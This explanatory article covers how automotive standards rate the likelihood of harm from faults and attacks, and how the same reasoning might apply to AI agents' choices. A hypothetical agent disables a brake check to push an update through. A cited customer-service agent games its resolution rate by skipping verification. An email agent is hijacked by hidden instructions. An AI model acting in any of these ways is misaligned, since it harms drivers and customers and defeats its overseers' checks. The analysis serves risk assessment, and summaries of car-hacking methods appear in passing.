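# Rating the likelihood of harm from random faults, deliberate attacks and AI agents' own choices

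## What does "likelihood" mean for a fault, an attack and an agent's choice?

Engineers who assess the risk of a machine estimate how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. The second estimate depends heavily on the cause. A car can lose its brakes because a chip in the brake controller fails, or because an intruder reaches the controller over the car's wireless connection and disables it. It could also lose them because an AI agent, given the task of installing a software update, switches off a brake check that keeps rejecting the update and installs it anyway. The third case is hypothetical, though AI agents did break into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. The driver loses the brakes in all three cases, but anyone rating the danger in advance needs different evidence for each, and car makers already use one procedure for faults and another for attacks.

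"Likelihood" is the umbrella word for any rating of how readily or how often a harm comes about. Each procedure fills it differently.

### What the two automotive standards are for

ISO 26262 is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Its vocabulary volume, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), limits the series to hazards that arise when safety-related electrical or electronic systems malfunction. It names two sources of risk, random hardware failures and systematic failures.

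A random hardware failure is a physical failure at an unpredictable time that follows a probability distribution. Engineers can still predict the rate of such failures with reasonable accuracy, as Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a page from the manual of a safety-analysis tool, notes. The tool measures this rate in FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. If a chip has a constant rate λ of 100 FIT, the chance that it fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. Over 10,000 hours of driving, the chance is about one in a thousand, or roughly a thousand cars in a fleet of a million.

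A systematic fault is a flaw in design, specification or software that produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, contrasts systematic failures, which occur deterministically, with random ones, whose probability can be calculated. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a review for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, points out that software does not fail randomly as hardware does, and that most software-related accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The review adds that components can interact to create a hazard even when none of them has failed. The update agent may well be such a case, with every part of the system working until the check is switched off.

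Engineers rate a hazard through a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a step in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which ISO has marked for revision. They grade the severity of the injury, the exposure (how often a vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction could hurt someone) and the controllability (how well the people involved can still avert the harm). A table converts these grades into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which determines how rigorous the development has to be. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) applies this method to ordinary brakes. In one scenario, a driver brakes hard in heavy traffic at 40 to 100 km/h and loses control of the car's forward motion. The hazard is rated D because the injuries could be fatal, the situation comes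 up often and the driver can do little. A broken circuit and a corrupted program would lead to the same rating, since the table doesn't take the cause of the malfunction into account.

For deliberate attacks, ISO wrote a second standard with SAE International, an association of engineers. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), also known as ISO/SAE 21434, defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions to realise a threat scenario. It defines an attacker as a person, group or organisation that carries one out, which leaves out software acting on its own. The standard expresses risk in terms of impact and attack feasibility, which is how easily someone could carry out the attack. Analysts grade feasibility in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), an attack that takes very high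 effort has very low feasibility. A risk matrix then combines feasibility with impact, according to *Attack Path*, a glossary entry from the software vendor itemis.

Both procedures combine a grade for how bad the harm is with something that stands for likelihood, either by multiplying the two or by looking them up in a table.

### Three questions inside one word

Exposure and attack feasibility occupy the same place in the calculation but measure different things. An accident can become more likely because the dangerous situation arises more often, because the harmful act becomes easier, or because someone becomes more willing to commit it. An assessment therefore needs separate answers for how often the situation arises, whether someone could carry out the act in it, and whether they would.

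Neither standard makes this split, but it helps to compare their ratings. If an actor meets n such situations in a year, could carry out the act in a share c of them, and does so in a share w of those, the expected number of harmful acts is n × c × w. Suppose an agent runs into a blocking check 200 times a year and has the access to switch it off in half of those cases. If it does so in one in a hundred of the cases where it has access, the expected number is one harmful act a year. If it does so in one in ten thousand, the expected number is one a century. These figures are invented, but they show how much the result can depend on w when the situation and the access stay the same. An average of one in a hundred may also combine a great many situations where the agent never touches the check with a few where it nearly always switches it off.

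A chip doesn't choose or act, so the second and third questions reduce to its physical failure rate, and exposure covers the first.

The third question, whether someone wants to cause the harm, does apply to an intruder, but the security analyst usually assumes that the answer is yes and rates only the effort an attack would take. ISO/SAE describes the analysis as an exploration of what "abstract adversarial actors with malicious intent" might do. itemis' *Attack Feasibility* explains that attackers take the path of least effort rather than acting at random, so a probability of occurrence would be the wrong thing to rate. The effort rating does carry some information about willingness, because an easy attack will tempt more people than a difficult one, but it includes no separate estimate of whether anybody wants a particular car's brakes to fail.

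For the update agent, the uncertainty shifts to whether it would switch the check off, which nobody knows without evidence. Its job may require permission to change the check's settings, and switching the check off may take one line of configuration, so its c is close to one. In an analysis that presumes malice, such low effort would be alarming in itself. But it is normal for an agent with broad access, which could easily do many harmful things on any day and may do none of them.

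### Capability and propensity

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps and can act on other systems. *PropensityBench* (2025), a suite of tests for agents, contrasts them with traditional language models, which mainly return text. An agent makes decisions and acts on them, typically without a user intervening during the task.

Research on AI evaluation calls what an agent "could" do its capability and what it "would" do its propensity. Capability is what an agent can do when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) requires only that it would "usually" succeed, barring unfavourable background conditions. Propensity is how often an agent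 does something in a given kind of situation when it is able to. An agent that leaves the brake check alone because it cannot find the setting therefore provides no evidence about its propensity.

That confusion turns up in safety tests. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examined phone-operating agents at moments where safety was at stake, and separated safe choices from unsafe choices and from failures to do anything useful. General skill with a phone did not reliably predict safe choices. Failures to do anything useful tracked skill more closely, and they increased when the researchers removed the visual input. An agent can therefore look harmless because it lacks skill, which an upgrade could change. The study was conducted offline and within the Chinese mobile ecosystem, so its proportions may not hold elsewhere, but the same ambiguity would arise with any agent that can act.

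*PropensityBench* addresses the same problem in its test design. Each scenario gives the agent a concrete task and tools that would complete it by using a dangerous capability. If the agent has not completed the task, further messages increase the pressure. Because the tools already provide the capability, using them reflects the agent's choice rather than its skill.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. In a standard model of test performance, the probability of success on an item rises with ability θ:

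P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the difficulty of the item, a sets how steeply the curve climbs, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one and rescale the product by a factor A:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

The result is a hill-shaped curve between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. If the propensity is risk aversion, a system fails the item if it is reckless or too cautious to take a good bet. Across the models they tested, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone, which gives some support for separating what a system could do from what it would do. The evidence comes from traits such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, which are very different from disabled brakes. Their θ is also a position on a scale of temperament, whereas a likelihood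 rating needs a frequency. A more reckless system would presumably switch off more checks, but how many more would have to be measured separately.

Such measurements are hard to get when the conditions of use are unclear. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats propensity as varying with those conditions, and concludes that the less a deployer knows about them, the more the evaluation has to rely on capability. In the notation above, a deployer who rates an agent by capability alone sets w to one, as a security analyst does for an intruder. This is cautious, but it gives an agent that almost never does harm the same rating as an equally capable one that often does.

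### Harmful choice, mistake, hijacking and misuse

An agent makes a harmful choice when it picks a harmful method that nobody told it to use, even though it could have done something harmless, such as stopping. The update agent could have reported that the check rejected the update and done nothing more.

The same log entry, "brake check disabled", can also result from an honest mistake, for example if the agent misread the documentation and took the check for a duplicate of another test. One way to tell such a mistake from a harmful choice is to ask what the agent would have done with better information. The mistaken agent would have left the check on if the documentation had been clear, whereas an agent making a harmful choice already had the information it needed and switched the check off anyway. Mistakes are more like faults in that an error rate can describe them. IADC Lexicon counts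 human slips from inattention, stress or tiredness as random failures.

It is not always clear whether an agent has made a mistake or a harmful choice. *Risks of agentic systems*, guidance from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, lists two different examples as agent failures. In the first, a code-review agent recommends a library function that does not exist, which is plainly a mistake. In the second, a customer-service agent refunds every complaint without verification in order to raise its "resolution rate". Nobody told the agent to skip verification, and it could have verified the complaints, so the case fits the definition of a harmful choice. GovTech, however, describes the agent as misinterpreting its objective and blames a poorly specified reward and weak safeguards. Both descriptions can be true, because a badly set goal may explain why an agent picks a harmful means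 even when a harmless one is available.

In a hijacking, a human attacker plants an instruction in material that the agent will read, and the agent carries it out as though it came from its operator. In GovTech's example, hidden text in an email tells an email agent to forward the last 30 days of messages to an outside address. If an attacker planted a line in the update package telling the agent to disable the brake check, the attack would fit the security standard fairly well, since an analyst could grade how much effort it takes to place such a line where the agent will read it.

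In misuse, a malicious user tells the agent to disable the brakes, and the agent obeys. This is not a harmful choice in the sense defined above, because the harmful means comes from the instruction. An agent can also have a propensity to obey such orders, but measuring it requires a different test. If a user writes only "get this update in, whatever it takes" and the agent disables the check, the choice is still the agent's, because the instruction names no harmful means. The wording may well make that choice more likely.

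"Choice" here means only that the system had more than one course open to it and took one of them, so none of this requires a view on whether agents are conscious or have intentions like a person's. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* calls assessments of this kind behavioural, meaning that they treat the system as a black box and measure its outputs across various situations. The paper gives a practical reason for this approach, which is that researchers do not yet understand the models' internals well enough to use them to evaluate safety rigorously. To estimate w for the update agent, a tester counts the times the check blocked the task and the agent could have switched the check off, and then counts how many of those times it did.

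## How does functional safety rate exposure to a dangerous fault?

A safety engineer rating a brake fault first assumes that the fault has happened, then asks what the car might be doing at that moment. The engineer doesn't start by counting how often brakes fail, as a tester would count an agent's choices. ISO 26262 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). But a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) has no step for calculating that probability. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a paper on risk in automated driving, describes the probability as implicit in the grades for severity, exposure and controllability.

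### From a malfunction to a hazardous event

The work starts with an item definition, which describes what a function does, what its limits are and how it interacts with the rest of the vehicle. Schildbach (2018) notes in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that technical details such as the software architecture do not matter yet. For headlamps, the definition would cover when they have to light the road and how far ahead.

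Engineers then work out how the function could go wrong. Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi (2024), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI*, describe a method that applies guide words such as "no", "unintended", "late" and "intermittent" to the function. For headlamps, "no" means the lamps go out, and "unintended" means the main beam comes on by itself and dazzles oncoming drivers. Some combinations make no sense, since a function that is only on or off cannot deliver "more".

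Whether a malfunction can hurt anyone depends on the situation. Headlamps that fail at noon are a nuisance, but if they fail at night on an unlit country road, the driver can't see the next bend. Engineers call the combination of a hazard and an operational situation a hazardous event, and they grade each event separately.

Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Controllability runs from C0 (people can generally avert the harm) to C3 (they can hardly avert it, or not at all). Schildbach's account bases this rating on an average driver in suitable condition with standard training. The definition that Van Eikema Hommes quotes also covers passengers and people near the vehicle, so a pedestrian's chance of jumping aside counts. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and concerns only the situation.

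### Exposure by frequency and by duration

Engineers can express exposure as how often a situation arises or as the share of operating time it takes up. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, reproduces the frequency version from an annex to the standard:

| Class | How often the situation arises |
|---|---|
| E1 | Less than once a year for the great majority of drivers |
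| E2 | A few times a year for the great majority of drivers |
| E3 | Once a month or more for an average driver |
| E4 | On almost every drive, on average |

E0, the class below E1, covers situations so rare that engineers need not determine an ASIL. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tree falling into the gap between a car and the vehicle ahead, with an illustrative rate of about six events in a billion hours. BMW based its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams, on this framework.

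In the duration version, engineers rate exposure by the share of total operating time spent in the situation. E2 usually covers shares below 1 per cent, E3 those from 1 to 10 per cent, and E4 those above 10 per cent. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of failing lights, for which the engineer estimates the share of driving done at night, often assuming that a passenger car operates for 400 hours a year. If a car spends 20 of those hours on unlit roads in the dark, the share is 5 per cent and the class is E3.

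Exposure can be rated by how often a situation occurs or by the share of time spent in it, and you can convert one to the other if you know how long the situation lasts. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) accepts either form, giving "once per hour" and "about 1% of the time" as examples. The two would describe the same situation if it lasted 36 seconds each time.

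Which version fits depends on how the harm comes about. Werling and colleagues separate short-lived situations, in which the system has to react at once, from lasting ones, in which it can fail at any moment. A slower vehicle that cuts in abruptly is short-lived, so its frequency matters:

injury rate = (λₛ · p_b) · p_c · pᵢ

Here λₛ is how often per hour the situation arises and p_b is the probability that the system misbehaves when it does. The other two factors are the probability that a collision follows (p_c) and the probability that the collision injures someone (pᵢ). Following a truck is a lasting situation, so its share of driving time matters:

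injury rate = (pₛ · λ_b) · p_c · pᵢ

Now pₛ is the share of driving time spent in the situation, and λ_b is the rate per hour at which the system misbehaves in that situation. Suppose a car spends a fifth of its driving time following another vehicle, and wrongly accelerates once per million hours of following. It then does so once per five million hours of driving.

It is not always obvious whether to rate exposure by frequency or duration, and Krisper objects that switching from one to the other can change the grade entirely. A commuter who takes a motorway exit ramp on almost every drive has an exposure of E4 by frequency. But half a minute on the ramp in an hour's drive is less than 1 per cent of operating time, which is E2 by duration. Krisper also finds the frequency classes vague, because they do not define where "a few times a year" ends or how many drivers make up a great majority.

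Driving data can replace some of this guesswork. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes counting how often a type of scenario occurs in recorded driving. The counts give the probability P(n) of meeting the scenario n times in an hour, and exposure is the expected number of encounters per hour, the sum of n · P(n). If 90 of 100 recorded hours contain no cut-in, 8 contain one and 2 contain two, exposure is 0.12 per hour, or about one cut-in every eight hours. The recordings have to come from the conditions in which the system will operate. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, cautions that records of human drivers may not fit automated vehicles, which may drive differently and so meet different situations.

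### From three grades to an ASIL

With the grades in hand, the engineer reads the ASIL from a table:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
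| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

QM stands for quality management and means that ordinary good engineering is enough. Half of the 36 combinations are rated QM. Schildbach's shortcut for the whole table is to add the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower sum gives QM, and so does a zero in any of the three grades, whatever the sum. Adding the grades is convenient but questionable, because they are ranks rather than quantities.

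Suppose the engineer grades the headlamp failure S3 because a crash in the dark could kill, E3 because the situation takes up 5 per cent of operating time, and C2 because many drivers would manage to stop. The three numbers add up to 8, so the event is ASIL B. The engineer then writes a safety goal, for example that both lamps must not go out at once. If one goal covers several hazardous events, it takes the highest ASIL among them, as Abbaspour and colleagues explain.

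Changing the exposure rating by one class can move the result by a whole ASIL level. In an example from Werling and colleagues, an automated car has to notice a stationary vehicle that partly blocks the lane. They assume, for illustration, one such encounter every 50 operating hours. At 400 hours a year that comes to eight encounters, which fits their grade of E2, and with S3 and C3 the event is ASIL B. Four more encounters a year would make it a monthly event, which would raise the exposure to E3 and the result to ASIL C. The level affects development cost, since Krisper estimates that a drop from ASIL D to ASIL C halves the development effort.

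Exposure matters even more when nobody is driving. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes controllability as potentially problematic for uncrewed vehicles. Schildbach expects the controllability grade to rise to C3 for most events in highly automated vehicles, because the occupant may be unable to take control. For a hazard that could kill, severity and controllability are then both at their maximum, so exposure alone determines whether the integrity level is A, B, C or D.

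### How often the fault itself occurs

None of the three grades depends on how often the malfunction happens. In Werling and colleagues' formula for short-lived situations, λₛ corresponds to exposure, p_c to controllability and pᵢ to severity. Only the remaining factor, p_b, describes the system's own misbehaviour, and the table has no grade for it.

According to Kugler Maag, exposure estimates how likely a driver is to be in a situation where an error may have an impact, not how often a fault can occur. Readers often confuse the two, and even specialists do. Abbaspour and colleagues, in a paper on automating the procedure, describe exposure as the frequency or likelihood of the hazard itself.

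*Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) rates some events ASIL C, largely because cars spend so much time on city roads and highways. The paper considers this too strict, since a cruise control would rarely malfunction at high speed on a city road. This is partly right, because if the harm requires high speed, the situation to grade is fast driving in a city, which is rarer than city driving as a whole. However, the rarity of the malfunction cannot lower the grade. The ASIL determines how much effort goes into preventing the malfunction, so an engineer who assumed it was already rare would be relying on prevention work that had not yet been done.

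An engineer can also define situations too narrowly. If city driving takes up 30 per cent of operating time, it is rated E4. Splitting it into six situations of 5 per cent each produces six events rated E3, and every ASIL falls by one level although the driver spends just as long in the city.

Engineers consider the failure rate only after fixing the ASIL, which sets a target for random hardware failures. Schildbach lists the 2011 edition's targets for failures that violate the safety goal as up to 10 FIT (10⁻⁸ per hour) at ASIL D and up to 100 FIT (10⁻⁷ per hour) at ASIL B and C, with no figure for ASIL A. The target covers all the hardware behind the goal, so if a control unit contributes 3 FIT at ASIL D, the other components can contribute up to 7 FIT. Engineers add up the contributions with methods such as fault tree analysis, using failure rates from databases and experience. Because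 ASIL B and C share a target, lowering the exposure rating from E3 to E2 may relax the development process without raising the permitted rate of hardware failures.

Systematic faults have no such target. Schildbach notes that engineers cannot test software as exhaustively as hardware. Redundancy is of limited help, since separate teams writing the same program are likely to make the same errors. Werling and colleagues add that there is no broadly accepted method for validating software reliability statistically. ISO 26262 therefore calls for rigour in design, review and testing instead of a rate. In *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard*, a presentation on a 2009 draft, Van Eikema Hommes (2012) doubted that this was enough, because the draft offered no way to identify the design errors that could cause a hazard. An ASIL D rating for software thus specifies how carefully to develop it, but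 gives no estimate of how often it will do something dangerous.

The only way software can acquire a rate is through a "proven in use" argument, which lets a manufacturer reuse a component if its field record shows few enough incidents. Schildbach gives the limits as 1 FIT (one incident per billion hours) for ASIL D, 10 for C, 100 for B and 1,000 for A. At 400 hours a year each, 2.5 million cars would take a year to accumulate a billion hours. Industry representatives complained that collecting enough data takes too long, according to Van Eikema Hommes's presentation.

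### What happens when the fleet grows

The exposure classes refer to an average driver or to the great majority of drivers, so the number of vehicles fitted with a part does not count. A manufacturer that sells a thousand cars and one that sells ten million arrive at the same class for the same situation. The hardware targets are also rates per hour of operation. At 10 FIT and 400 hours a year, a car has a chance of about four in a million per year of a hardware failure that violates the goal. That means four such failures a year in a fleet of a million and forty in a fleet of ten million, though not every one of them will coincide with a dangerous situation. (Schildbach remarks that systems developed under the standard usually do far better than the targets.)

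This makes sense if the aim is to protect each driver equally, since a neighbour owning the same model doesn't make a driver less safe. But the ASIL therefore doesn't reflect how many people a product will hurt in total.

The difference matters most for systematic faults. A situation that a driver meets once in ten years is rated E1, but in a fleet of a million cars it arises 100,000 times a year, or about 270 times a day. If the cars share a software flaw that this situation triggers, every car that meets it will react in the same wrong way. A random hardware failure would matter only if the situation arose in the particular car with the broken part.

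### How a potentially fatal hazard can end up with no ASIL

Van Eikema Hommes's 2016 review for NHTSA gives an example of a severe hazard that is rated only QM because its exposure and controllability grades are low. A driver leaves a highway on a curved exit ramp with adaptive cruise control on, a system that keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The front radar has limits on a tight curve, so the system may fail to slow the car safely, and the car may hit the one in front. Using the examples in the standard's annex, the review grades a rear-end collision of this kind S3 for severity and leaving a highway by a ramp E2 for exposure. The nearest entry for controllability, the unavailability of a driver assistance system, is C0 or C1. The result is QM either way, because the grades add up to 6 with C1 and include a zero with C0.

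The review finds no evidence that drivers can cope so easily, and accidents in aircraft cockpits give reason to worry whenever a human and an automatic system share control. A sound controllability grade would require tests with a representative sample of drivers, and the result would depend on how the finished system warns them. But engineers assign the ASIL early in development, before those warnings have been designed. Exposure ratings have a similar weakness, because data from older vehicles may not apply to a new one. ISO 26262 allows experts to estimate where data are missing, but the review cites psychological research showing that people judge rare events poorly and give too much weight to those they can picture vividly.

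The exit ramp is an imperfect test of ISO 26262. The standard does not cover a system's nominal performance, and a radar that cannot see around a tight bend may be working as designed. This limitation fits better under ISO 21448, a companion standard for systems that cause harm without malfunctioning. But the arithmetic would be the same if a defective radar had caused the late braking.

The main defence of the procedure, which the review itself gives, is that a hazard's overall ASIL has to come from its worst operating situation. Late braking behind another car can also happen on a straight highway, where drivers spend a lot of time. With S3, E4 and the same C1, that event would be rated ASIL B, and so would a safety goal that covered both events. The rule helps less with a failure that occurs only on tight ramps, because there is no worse situation to raise the rating. It also works only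 if an engineer has thought of the worse situation.

When valid statistics are unavailable, the review recommends the most cautious assumption, a probability of 100 per cent, so that severity alone determines the rating. It cites DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, as a precedent. In the ASIL table this would mean treating every event as E4 and C3, so S3 would always give D, S2 would give C and S1 would give B. The exit ramp example would go from no ASIL to ASIL D, the highest. Some in the industry object to the cost, while others reply that large production volumes would absorb it. A less discussed drawback is that every potentially fatal hazard would get the same rating, whether it threatened drivers daily or once in a lifetime, and engineers would need another way to decide what to work on first.

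NHTSA's later research still used the standard's procedure. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, 2018) followed the ISO 26262 concept phase, which includes the HARA, for a system that steers continuously to keep a car in its lane.

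## How does automotive cybersecurity rate the feasibility of an attack?

Headlamps can also go out because an attacker has switched them off. The driver faces the same dark road, but a security analyst rates the feasibility of the attack, which is high when the attack takes little work. The analyst doesn't estimate how many hours a year the car spends on dark roads, because an attacker can wait for a suitable night.

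### From an asset to a risk value

A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) starts with an asset, which ISO/SAE defines as an object that has value or contributes to value. The asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability may need protection. A damage scenario describes what happens to a road user when that protection fails, and a threat scenario describes what could make it fail. An attack path is the series of deliberate actions an attacker uses to carry out a threat scenario.

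*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's example. The asset is the message that turns a car's headlamps on or off. In the damage scenario, the lamps go out while the car is travelling at medium speed at night, and it hits a tree. The threat scenario is a forged "off" message. To send one, the attacker breaks into the navigation unit over Bluetooth and makes it transmit false signals, which a gateway forwards to the switch that powers the lamps.

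Analysts rate the impact in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), each from negligible to severe. They derive the safety grade from ISO 26262. Each attack path then gets a feasibility rating from very low to high, and a matrix turns impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5:

| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
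| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the example, the impact of the crash is severe and the feasibility of the forgery is medium, so the risk value is 4. A second attack floods the network with messages, which leaves the automatic headlights stuck on dipped beam. It requires a Bluetooth dongle in the car's diagnostic socket and control of the driver's phone. Its feasibility is low and its impact is moderate, so the risk value is 2.

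The company then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept each risk. In Breier and Hou's experience, many companies reduce every risk rated 3 or higher (*Automotive Hardware Attacks*, 2026). Under that rule, feasibility can determine whether a company reduces a risk with any impact above negligible, since even a moderate impact is rated 3 if the attack is easy enough.

The standard requires a feasibility rating but does not prescribe a method. An annex gives three example methods, one based on attack potential, one on a scoring system for software vulnerabilities, and one on the attack vector.

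### Adding up the effort of an attack

Attack potential is the effort that an attack demands. The method comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and adds up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to a month 4, up to six months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
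| Knowledge of the component | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. The window of opportunity covers what kind of access the attacker needs and for how long. Specialised equipment is fairly easy for an attacker to obtain, while bespoke equipment must be specially made.

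These automotive values are the same in Breier and Hou and in *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023). Some papers give older values. For example, *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* gives 10 points instead of 17 for an attack that takes up to six months, in its account of EVITA, an earlier scheme based on ISO/IEC 18045. The difference can change a rating. An attack that takes five months and scores 10 points on the other factors totals 27 (very low) on the automotive scale, but 20 (low) on the older one.

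*Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) describes a headlamp attack through the car's cellular connection. The paper uses a draft of the standard and calls its inputs samples that may not reflect reality, but the example shows how the sum is calculated. Breaking into the navigation unit takes an expert 14 days. Making the unit transmit false signals takes an expert seven days and requires restricted information. Getting the gateway to forward them takes a proficient attacker one day and also requires restricted information. Every step needs only standard equipment, and access is unlimited.

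For each factor, Dantas and colleagues count the most demanding step. That means 4 points for time, 6 for expertise and 3 for knowledge:

4 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 13

The feasibility only just rates as high. If the window of opportunity were "easy" rather than "unlimited", the total would be 14 and the feasibility would be medium. Dantas and colleagues assume a major safety impact, so the risk value would then drop from 4 to 3.

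The result also depends on how the analyst combines the steps. For each factor, Unger and colleagues add the points of all the steps that have to succeed, up to that factor's maximum. This gives the headlamp attack 5 points for time, 8 for expertise and 6 for knowledge, a total of 19, which is rated medium. Adding is reasonable for time, because each step takes the attacker more days. It is harder to justify for expertise, because the attacker can use the same expertise in more than one step.

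### Scoring access instead of effort

The annex's second approach borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to score weaknesses in software. It multiplies four weights to get an exploitability value E:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V, the attack vector, depends on where the attacker has to be. It is 0.85 for an attack over a wide network such as the internet, 0.62 from an adjacent network or within short radio range, 0.55 for local access to the system, and 0.20 for physical access. C is 0.77 for an attack of low complexity and 0.44 for one of high complexity. P falls from 0.85 to 0.27 as the attack requires more access rights. U is 0.85 if the attack works without any action by a user and 0.62 if a user has to act.

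A value of 1.05 or less means very low feasibility. Further thresholds separate low, medium and high, up to a maximum of 3.89.

If the cellular headlamp attack is complex but requires no access rights and no help from the driver, E = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 2.22, which is well above the lowest band. If the same attack required physical access, V would be 0.20 and E about 0.52, so its feasibility would be very low. A remote attack scores about the same, with E at about 0.51, if it is complex, requires extensive access rights and depends on a user's help.

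The attack-vector approach keeps only V and skips the arithmetic:

| Where the attacker has to be | Feasibility |
|---|---|
| Network | High |
| Adjacent | Medium |
| Local | Low |
| Physical | Very low |

An analyst can apply this mapping before anybody has designed the details, because it doesn't require guessing how long an attack would take. It gives the Bluetooth attack on the headlamps a medium rating and the cellular one a high rating, matching the ratings above. However, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, expect that the three approaches would hardly ever produce the same values, although a company may use any of them.

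### How one attack can get any of the four ratings

The approaches differ most on attacks that require physical access. Breier and Hou show that CVSS and the attack-vector mapping rate every such attack very low, however weak the component. For the mapping this is obvious. For CVSS it follows from the weights, because even with the other three at their highest,

E = 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.91

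which is still below 1.05. A secret key that the whole fleet shares, behind an open port left over from development, therefore gets the same rating as a key inside a tested security chip. Both end up with a risk value of 1 or 2. Breier and Hou applied the two approaches to seven physical attacks on a representative gateway, and a company that acts from 3 upwards would not have acted on any of them.

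Published attacks suggest that needing physical access is a poor reason to dismiss an attack. Breier and Hou examined ten attacks from 2008 to 2025, all of which required physical access to a component at some stage. Eight of them yielded software or secrets shared across many vehicles, or defeated a check on which other protections depended. In one case from 2016, researchers used standard programming tools to read master keys out of a control unit. After that, they needed to intercept only one radio signal to clone a remote key. An attacker could therefore buy a control unit, extract the keys once, and use them against other people's cars. Breier and Hou selected only successful attacks, so the ten cases cannot show how often such attempts fail.

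Attack potential has no such ceiling, but its result can vary enormously. One of Breier and Hou's examples uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a processor at the moment when it checks whether a software update is genuine. They assign 4 points for equipment and none for knowledge. The remaining factors depend on who attacks and when:

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Window | Total | Feasibility |
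|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develops the method, has own unit | 17 | 6 | 0 | 27 | Very low |
| Repeats a published method on own unit | 1 | 6 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Repeats it in a workshop | 1 | 6 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Repeats it on a stranger's car | 1 | 6 | 10 | 21 | Low |

The car is the same in every row, but if the impact is major, the risk value ranges from 1 to 4. Part of this variation is legitimate, since an attack becomes easier once somebody has published instructions. But someone who later reads a rating of "very low" can't tell whether the component is strong or whether the analyst pictured an attacker with little time and no instructions.

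Some attacks vary less. Reading a key through an open port scores between 3 and 13 points, so its feasibility is always rated high. Breier and Hou also estimated the inputs themselves from published attacks, and did not test whether other analysts would choose the same ones.

The proposed remedy is to rate the attack for someone who follows a known method, and to assume that this person has the widest access of anyone who could cause the damage. A design gets no credit for resisting the attack until there is evidence that it does. The electromagnetic attack would then score 11 and count as highly feasible. This is strict, but cars stay in service for well over a decade, which leaves plenty of time for a method to become public. Smart card evaluators already rate the effort of devising an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not.

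### Disagreement over the window of opportunity

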